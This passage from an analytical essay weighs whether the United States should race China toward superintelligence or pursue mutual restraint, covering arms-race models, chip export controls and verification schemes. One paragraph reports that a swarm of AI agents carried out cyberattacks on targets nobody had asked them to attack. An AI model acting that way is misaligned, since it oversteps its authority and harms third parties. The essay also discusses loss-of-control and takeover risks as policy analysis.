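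The two papers partly answer different questions. Goldstein and Salib compare a race with a truce that both sides keep, whereas Roussel and colleagues ask whether each side would want to keep it. The footrace analogy leaves out the possibility that one runner agrees to cancel the race and then runs anyway. Chinese progress therefore seems to give both countries more reason to want an agreement and, unless they greatly fear losing control, more temptation to break it. The papers also disagree about whether a small lead is worth much, and nobody knows whether a small lead in superintelligence would be. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause look limited now but are improving as more people come to fear losing control.

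### The shared argument

These authors differ in emphasis, but their case rests on three premises.

1. Hostility creates the race. A China that would otherwise hold back will race if it expects the United States to race and to use the result against it.
2. Racing cuts safety work, which makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI.
3. The loss falls on both sides, whichever of them built the AI.

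If all three are true, a United States that wrongly treats China as greedy helps to bring about a disaster that it will share.

Premise 3 is the least controversial, since many advocates of racing agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. Premise 2 is plausible, but nobody has measured how much risk a race would add.

The argument depends most on premise 1, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, because a Chinese superintelligence would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares about its own survival will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. Premises 2 and 3 can both be true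 in this example, and the United States still races. Restraint is better only if it brings the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, and premise 1 is the reason to think that it could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this point is important. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they argue that no rival is certain to do so.

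Premise 1 could also be false because China would hold back however hostile Washington became. That would weaken the case much less, because although H would be smaller, the United States would still risk losing control of its own project, even without a rival to race against.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) examined the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Others make the stronger claim that the rhetoric can cause a race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but say that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the narrative takes hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American race might persuade Chinese leaders that they must race to avoid domination,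 and that mutual restraint is hopeless. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a 2026 Cambridge anthology argue that the race framing can be self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

There is a little direct evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant pointed out that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, American hostility does damage partly by weakening the people in Beijing who would favour restraint.

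Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology researcher who worked in China for about two decades, gives another example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He says that the day after American chip restrictions took effect, Chinese officials called his friends in the semiconductor industry to offer them money and customers. The government later made data centres buy some of their chips from domestic firms. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls drive a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

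This evidence consists of one conference remark, one man's recollections and a forecast. Graylin's story is also about American pressure leading China to build a chip industry, not to race to superintelligence. He says China later turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, to protect its own manufacturers. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably have accepted them.

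The authors' own history of the race story also raises a difficulty. American companies have been telling it since about 2017, and the United States has severely restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet these writers say China is still not racing. If years of hostility have not started a Chinese race, it is unclear why more would. One possible answer is that hostility might begin to matter only once Chinese leaders took superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues suggest, in another context, that policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. But leaders who took it seriously might race even against a friendly United States, because they could not be sure what the next president would do. Premise 1 remains plausible but largely untested.

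### A rival that only pretends to hold back

The obvious objection is that China might sign an agreement, keep building in secret, and take a lead it never meant to share while the United States held back. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a case much like this, which they call Subversion. The leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the trailing state sees a small chance of overtaking it and races. This can happen even if the trailing state is no greedier than the leader, as long as it doesn't fear losing control enough to pause too.

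Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma a state has no reason to cheat unless it thinks the other side is cheating, so verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. They add that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide easily, and that the prospect of war may be enough enforcement. Whether inspectors could catch a cheat is a separate and difficult question.

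This reply is weak because Katzke and Futerman assume that every state puts survival first, which amounts to assuming that China is a security seeker. The objection denies exactly that. They can fairly say that advocates of racing usually describe the American motive as defensive, but those advocates may not think the same of China's. Trusting a greedy state more may only make it easier for that state to cheat. Katzke and Futerman do not rely on trust alone, however. In the AI Frontiers version, they want President Trump to force China to negotiate by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad.

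Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory, both governments would have less need to watch everyone else's AI if they were confident that the laboratory had the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals, as a precedent for inspection, but they admit that its verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. A government that cheated could also use what it learned in the joint laboratory to get ahead in a secret one. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that many details remain to be worked out.

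Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that cheated would gain less than people fear, for the same reasons they doubt a decisive lead. They also want enforcement strong enough that cheating would not be worthwhile, perhaps through severe economic sanctions. But they acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist, and a state that expected to dominate the world would probably put up with sanctions for a while.

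Other suggestions need less trust. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning. He recommends starting with joint work on safety standards and verification, which would leave both sides free to keep competing. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They suggest that each country share what it learns about alignment, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

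The comparison with permissive action links is imperfect because they did not make Soviet warheads more powerful, while alignment methods could help a greedy government get a superintelligence to do what it wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that the danger of misuse may rise as the danger of misaligned AI falls. Sharing alignment research is probably still a good idea if losing control is the greater danger, but that does not show that the United States could safely slow down.

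### The race between companies

Another objection is that the race already exists and has little to do with governments. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story of a Chinese race is a dangerous fiction, but he agrees that the companies are racing. The headline of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* ends with "but U.S. companies are". If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing each other, a friendlier policy toward China would not stop them.

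Critics of the race reply that the companies use China to avoid rules that might slow them down. Transformer traces this argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." According to Graylin, the heads of Google's and Anthropic's AI work have recently said they would like to slow down but cannot, because China won't. Rendall and colleagues add that a state can sometimes stop a race to the bottom among firms within its own borders, which is much harder between states. On this view, Washington could regulate its companies if it stopped assuming that regulation helps China.

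That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A restrained policy would have to bind a country's own companies. But companies that lost their excuse would still have a motive, because they would still be competing for customers and investors. Rendall and colleagues mention market competition as a reason for loosening restraints but say little about how to control it. Recent American policy also suggests that easing pressure on China does not by itself slow the companies. The Trump administration has relaxed some controls on chip exports while trying to remove regulation at home.

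The company race also creates a problem for premise 1. A security-seeking China has as much reason to fear a superintelligence that belongs to an American company as one that belongs to the Pentagon, especially if Beijing expects Washington to take control of the company's project in a crisis. China might then race even if no American official had said anything hostile. Restraint would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials saw American companies slow down.

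## The case that misplaced trust is the costlier mistake

Leading American politicians of both parties and some executives at AI companies think the United States has more to lose by trusting China than by antagonising it. In terms of the break-even rule, they think T is far larger than H. Several also fear losing control of AI, and they see an American lead as the best protection against that too.

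### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument at length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with the military value of a technological lead. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country one to three years ahead might win as easily. It might even find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

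All this makes T enormous. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know what China wants, and he accepts that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. His case would hold even if p were fairly low, because the loss would be so great if the Party behaved badly.

He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. At some critical point, developers may need to slow down for six months to check that they can trust their systems, or switch much of their computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this. A country two months ahead would rush on for fear of the other side, and even if it won, it might bring the world to the edge of destruction. Rendall and colleagues also think close races are dangerous, but they want to avoid one by not racing, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to get far enough ahead that the race is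 no longer close.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by building a few more. Cheating brings a much larger advantage when arsenals are tiny or the technology is changing fast. He proposes negotiating once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

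### The case in Washington

The Biden and Trump administrations have both acted on a similar view. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration imposed controls on chip exports partly to hold a lead in AGI. The Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical about AGI and cared more about keeping American technology dominant worldwide. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes a race for global dominance, fits that emphasis. In September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "era of super intelligence", though the new name is weak evidence of what officials expect the technology to do.

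When a reporter in Ireland asked Trump that month whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". He also said that winning would help address the risks.

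Other politicians put the stakes just as high. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Taken literally, his remark would put the break-even probability close to zero, as offensive realism does. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned that a Chinese lead would strengthen China's weapons and its cyberattacks on American industry.

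In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, makes this case by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. He thinks Washington should keep that possibility in mind when it writes rules on AI safety. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a general aversion to the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy.

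Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries much more than Trump does about losing control of AI, but he still thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

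By September Amodei also wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

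Critics attacked this position from both directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that the winner of the AI race wins. In the Chinese state press, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless". Anthropic does compete with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially from some of the controls he wants, but that doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

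People who make this case often don't separate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that superintelligence could make authoritarian rule permanent, that a careless China could lose control of the AI it builds, and that a country can never win back a lost lead.

### Permanent authoritarian rule

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that check, because one leader could command robots that always obey and use AI systems to watch every citizen for signs of dissent. Coups and popular revolts would then be nearly impossible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House of Representatives that AI from authoritarian countries would carry authoritarianism within it, whatever its builders wanted (Clark, 2025).

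Aschenbrenner says he is worried partly because he thinks American values are better, but also because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a world that can still discover and correct its mistakes.

This description could fit either the Party making its rule over China permanent or Beijing imposing its will on other countries. A China that wanted only security might still do the first, because a government content with its borders can still be ruthless at home. An American lead would not necessarily prevent that, since Aschenbrenner's own proposed deal includes a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, which would leave the Party free to entrench itself. The argument for American firmness therefore rests mainly on the danger of Chinese domination abroad.

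That would take both a decisive advantage and the will to use it. As evidence of the will, Aschenbrenner cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and the threat to Taiwan. Most of this shows how the Party treats people it already rules. The threat to Taiwan is more direct evidence of its aims abroad, though Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory.

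Bauschard asks what China's advantage would consist of. A higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and one country could have the best models while the other had the best robots. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would supply the missing industry, as robot factories built more robot factories and the leader's economy outgrew its rival's within a decade. Bauschard's objection is strong if AI advances gradually and much weaker if Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI will change the economy.

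### A careless rival

The argument that a careless rival is dangerous does not depend on China being greedy. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei says that projects linked to the Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Aschenbrenner similarly worries that a rival with stolen technology could overtake the United States by taking less care.

This argument favours racing only if the leader uses its lead to prevent the follower's project, make it safer, or protect the world from its failure. Suppose an American project has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence and a Chinese project has a 20 percent chance. If the first country to succeed can stop the other from building it, an American win cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10. If both countries build it anyway, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8,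 or 28 percent, whoever succeeds first.

Aschenbrenner's proposal meets this condition in theory, because he wants the United States to enforce safety rules on everyone else. A coalition that merely shut China out would not meet it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this objection to Amodei's plan, arguing that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members alike.

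The evidence that China would be more careless is thin. The incident that helped change Amodei's mind happened at an American company, and he says similar but less serious ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner concedes that Beijing might decide AI threatened the Party and regulate it heavily, though he wouldn't count on it. A country may also cut corners because it is behind, in which case a larger American lead could make Chinese developers less careful. Amodei could reply that outsiders at least hear about American accidents, and that his embedded evaluators would help them hear about more. Outsiders wouldn't hear about accidents in a secret Chinese state project.

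### A lead that nobody can win back

During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more of them. Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that AI is different because better AI helps build better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says a country could lose a lead that is "never recoverable" because its rival's systems would keep improving faster than its own. If so, a pause that let China get ahead would be a permanent mistake.

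Elgan objects that advances in AI spread wherever they come from. China adopts American ones through open models, copying a model's abilities from its answers, hiring, academic collaboration and theft. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he warned in 2024 that China could easily steal what it needed from American laboratories. If a follower can catch up this way, leads are not permanent. Aschenbrenner could answer that a lead becomes permanent only once AI does most of the research, because a copy stolen six months earlier might then be hopelessly out of date. The argument therefore depends on how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level.

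The damage from misplaced trust also depends on which concession a government makes. Nobody can take back model weights once they are handed over or chips once they are sold. A pause can end, but the country that paused loses whatever ground its rival gained in the meantime. If the United States were twelve months ahead and paused for six while China secretly carried on at the same speed, it would resume six months ahead. With a lead of four months, it would resume two months behind. Amodei's limit on slowing down would prevent that outcome, provided he knows how large the lead is. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) similarly argues that a country considering a slowdown must get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

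Safety rules that stop well short of a pause would affect the race much less than a pause would. Scott Alexander grants that it matters enormously which country gets superintelligence first. But in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he concludes that such rules would affect the race too little to matter, and so little that it is unclear which side they would help.

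### Would Washington spend its lead?

Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on how much racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, how much safety work during the lead would lower it, and how likely Washington is to use the lead for that work. Suppose that racing to gain a two-year lead adds 4 percentage points to the risk, and that using the lead for safety work would subtract 10. Racing then makes AI safer only if the United States is more than 40 percent likely to use the lead that way.

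Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that in September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google all supported a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement in favour of one. The companies were willing to give up some of the lead over China, but Trump wanted to keep it, and he and his adviser David Sacks defended minimal regulation that month. Trump's attitude matters because, according to Amodei, some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult without the government's support.

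One weekend doesn't settle what a government would do in a crisis, and Aschenbrenner expected officials to take AI more seriously as its power became obvious. But his record on politics is mixed. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about political coalitions, and that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response he expected.

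The American lead may also be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but if American companies are only months ahead, they cannot gain that much time under his own limit unless China slows down too.

### Bargaining from strength

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks those who favour racing what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China, since there is little point in winning and then standing by while the other side catches up. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer a deal once victory is certain. But the United States could not bargain with the part of its lead it had already used on safety. If it used 20 months of a 24-month lead on alignment, it would have only four left when it negotiated.

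The deal would also require Beijing to trust a promise of non-interference from a country strong enough to break it, and Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies to American presidents too. Katzke and Futerman warn that Chinese leaders might attack before the American lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner likewise writes that there would be a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters early.

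Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for their agreement not to build bombs. The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and could jointly press smaller states to sign. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive than a few early atomic bombs, and that Beijing would take a mediocre deal over a war it expected to lose.

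### Do chip controls buy time or provoke China?

Chip export controls are the main tool for preserving the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic says the task for 2028 is mostly to avoid squandering an existing advantage by helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up, which makes the controls sound more like a refusal to help than an attack.

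Chinese leaders may not see the difference, and the controls have probably had both effects. A country that loses access to imported chips soon runs short of computing power, but it needs years to build its own chip industry. Speeding up Chinese chipmaking is therefore an acceptable side effect if superintelligence arrives within a few years, but if it takes fifteen, the controls may have produced a stronger and more hostile competitor by then. The Global Times article is weak evidence on this question, because a Chinese state newspaper would probably object to any control that worked.

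The tone of American policy may be easier to change than the controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Aschenbrenner's most urgent concern was security at American laboratories. He thought in 2024 that China could probably make enough adequate chips and could build power stations faster than the United States. Better security would protect the American lead without depriving China of anything it had a right to expect, so even somebody with a low p could support it.

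### Permanent losses on both sides

People who think misplaced trust is the worse mistake often say its harm would be permanent. Losing control of a superintelligence would also do permanent harm, so a government still has to judge how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

Suppose that racing against a security seeker would add 4 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Holding back against a greedy China would add 5 points, because a careless rival would get ahead. It would also add 30 points to the chance that Beijing permanently dominates the world. If domination is as bad as losing control, H is 4 and T is 35, so the break-even probability is 4/39, or 0.10. If domination is only a tenth as bad, perhaps because humanity would survive and might one day recover, T falls to 8 and the break-even probability rises to 0.33.

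These figures leave out Katzke and Futerman's worry that somebody in the United States could use AI to seize power. *China won't win the AI race* notes that some people fear both this and a Chinese version. Suppose an American race would add 10 percentage points to the chance of an American seizure of power, whichever type China is, and that this would be as bad as domination by Beijing. Firmness would then be more harmful against either type, so H would rise by the same amount that T falls.

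| How bad permanent domination is, compared with losing control | Break-even probability, ignoring a seizure of power at home | Break-even probability, counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Half as bad | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| A tenth as bad | 0.33 | 0.42 |

All the inputs are invented, but the last column has a large effect. Someone who fears permanent tyranny above everything has the most reason to care about this risk, because it removes most of the advantage that racing gained from that fear. Aschenbrenner's own reason for fearing lock-in also applies, since an American dictatorship would end the correction of mistakes just as surely as a Chinese one.

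Aschenbrenner and Amodei would dispute the 10 points. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitutional system to keep power divided, whereas in China one leader already holds most of it. If the figure were 2 points instead of 10, the break-even probability in the first row would be 0.15. To guard against the domestic danger, Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, let courts or legal panels switch such weapons off, and limit the government's use of bulk data about its citizens. Most of these safeguards need legislation, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI goes from an amusing toy to something that could match a country of geniuses. A faster race would leave Congress even less time to pass them.

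## Policies meant to work whichever type China is

Advocates of restraint and advocates of racing both have to guess what China wants. A third group looks for policies that would turn out tolerably well whether China is a security seeker or a greedy state, much as Jervis hoped to find policies that would not fail disastrously if the assumptions behind them were wrong. Small policies like this are easy to find, but it is harder to say what would work for the biggest question, how fast to build superintelligence.

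### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) develops this approach most fully. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a Yale law student who has built AI systems for the US government. They argue that confident advice about AI depends on unstated answers to three questions.

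1. Will AI progress speed up until it reaches superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, with systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others?
2. Will rivals find it easy to copy a breakthrough, or slow and expensive?
3. Is China truly racing to the frontier, or is it putting its money elsewhere and planning to imitate later?

Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

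| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a crash programme, tighten chip controls to the limit, and explore a fragile deal on mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the lead, and slow down alone if safety work needs time |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare the country for powerful AI in many hands |
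| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Holding back looks better, but China could race in secret |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily and spread American systems abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Compete mainly to spread American systems, since secrecy gains little |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete on deployment, as countries did over 5G networks |

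Officials then choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether a proposed policy makes sense there. They also have to consider the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World 1, even if those worlds seem unlikely. Sullivan and Feldman want them to identify which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse if the forecast changed, and which would do serious damage if the base case were wrong.

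Suppose an official thinks World 8 is most likely. Selling China large numbers of advanced chips looks harmless in that world and earns American companies money. In World 1, the same sales would help a racing China towards superintelligence, and nobody could get the chips back. The sales therefore fail the test even if the official thinks World 1 is improbable. Protecting model weights passes because it has little downside in World 8 and matters a great deal in World 1.

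The third question is close to the question of China's type, but it is about what China is doing, while the break-even rule is about what China wants. A security-seeking China might race out of fear, and a greedy China might be content to copy American models while it built robot factories and warships. China's behaviour could also change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing overnight. An official who correctly concludes that China isn't racing now has therefore learned only a little about what it would do later.

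Counting the worlds in which a policy does best would be a poor way to use the table, because a policy that is slightly better in seven worlds and catastrophic in the eighth may be the wrong choice. The article gives no probabilities that would settle such cases. It also treats loss of control as a risk to manage within some of the worlds, not as one of the questions that distinguish them. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that if superintelligence comes within reach, officials could add the question of whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. That question matters more than any of the original three for comparing Jervis's two mistakes, because the danger of superintelligence largely determines how bad a needless race would be.

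### Competing and reassuring at the same time

Nine months before Sullivan and Feldman's article, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Werner proposed a "dual-track strategy" in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). The United States would keep competing to lead in AI while working with China on dangers that threaten both countries.

Some supporters of these policies argue that China will have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. Chip controls have slowed China down, in their view, but have also taught companies such as DeepSeek to do more with fewer chips. They add that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so a country with ten times as much gets much less than ten times the performance and can't pull away forever. This is a good argument against counting on a permanent monopoly, but a weaker one against people who think a temporary lead would be decisive,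 or that AI will soon improve itself so fast that small leads grow.

For the reassuring half of the strategy, Brundage and Werner want American leaders to make clear that they don't intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power at home. If Party leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or put the whole industry behind one national champion. Brundage and Werner also think China could build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. So even an American who distrusts the Party has a reason not to frighten it. Glaser reached the same conclusion about rivals that are both greedy and afraid.

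Aschenbrenner would make a similar promise, but only after victory was certain. If Washington made the promise now, Beijing could still respond if it were broken. But promises are easy to make, and by Kydd's reasoning Beijing should discount one that a hostile American government would make too. Brundage and Werner also suggest that the federal government pay to fix security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. This is a little more convincing, because it would also protect Chinese computers that American spies might otherwise break into.

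For agreements that need more than goodwill, they expect each side to check the other's compliance by tracking its use of computing power. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

### What each measure costs under each type

A government can test measures one at a time. The table rates the cost of each measure relative to doing without it. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the costs.

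| Measure | Cost if China is a security seeker | Cost if China is greedy | Can Washington reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Very low | Very low | Yes |
| Safety rules for American companies alone | Low | Low for testing rules, high for a long pause | Yes, but it can't recover lost time |
| Chip controls | Moderate to high | Low | In law, but a Chinese chip industry would remain |
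| Chip sales | Low | High if the numbers are large | It can stop new sales but can't recall chips |
| Incident alerts | Very low | Low | Yes |
| Shared safety research | Very low | Low to moderate | No, because China would keep the knowledge |
| Verified limit on the largest training runs | Low | Low if inspectors catch cheating, very high if they don't | Yes, but a lost lead may stay lost |

Security for model weights is the easiest measure to recommend. A thief who copies the weights has the model for good, so leaving them exposed would be the irreversible mistake. Better security would also help against criminals and careless governments, as well as against a greedy China. Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to harden weights, training data and data centres in World 1, and they think model security would still matter in World 5, where nobody is close to superintelligence. The main objection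 comes from Katzke and Futerman, who worry that shutting out Chinese spies would give Beijing more reason to use force. That danger seems serious for a secret crash programme but small for ordinary companies that improve their security.

Rules that make American companies test their models also work whichever type China is, because they lower the chance of an accident without giving up much of the lead. Whether a long unilateral pause is wise depends on China's type. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down on its own in World 2, but they warn that in World 4 China might be racing in secret. A government that can't tell those worlds apart could adopt the testing rules now and draft rules for a pause without putting them into effect yet.

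An incident alert is a warning from one government to the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese servers without being told to, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. A greedy China might keep quiet about its own accidents and learn something from American warnings, but the United States would lose little.

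Shared safety research has a bigger downside if China is greedy, because methods for controlling AI would help Beijing control its own. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, looks for topics on which the two countries already largely agree. Another approach would be to start with tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, which help a government notice that a model is unsafe but do less than control methods to make it useful for conquest.

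Only the verified limit on training would restrain the race directly, but its downside also depends most on China's type. Sullivan and Feldman call such a deal fragile in World 1, because both sides would distrust each other, struggle to check compliance and gain a lot by cheating. They think it might be more viable in World 3, where powerful AI would spread to rogue states and terrorists unless the two governments worked together. Inspectors' chances of catching cheating largely determine whether the limit is a hedge against misjudging China or a gamble on its intentions.

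Being able to reverse a policy also raises the break-even probability. Suppose Washington could detect cheating and return to a firm policy within a year, and that a year of misplaced trust would cost 20 instead of the baseline 80. With H still at 20, the break-even probability rises from 0.20 to 20/(20 + 20), or 0.50. This puts a number on Jervis's margin of time and error. A fast takeoff would remove most of the benefit, because a year might be too long to wait.

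### Chip policy since 2025

Chip controls and chip sales pull in opposite directions, so a government that wants to hedge has to choose a policy between them. Washington has moved back and forth between tighter and looser controls several times since 2025.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), no replacement had appeared by June 2026. On September 30, 2025, the government extended trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, but it also suspended that change, for a year from November 10 (Federal Register, 2025).

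The United States next loosened its controls on the chips themselves. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exports that meet certain conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, Chinese buyers must keep out unauthorised users, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

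The cap is a regulatory hedge that would let a security-seeking China buy useful chips and stop a greedy one from buying more of them than the United States. According to Graylin, though, China turned the chips down to protect its own manufacturers, so the offer probably changed little.

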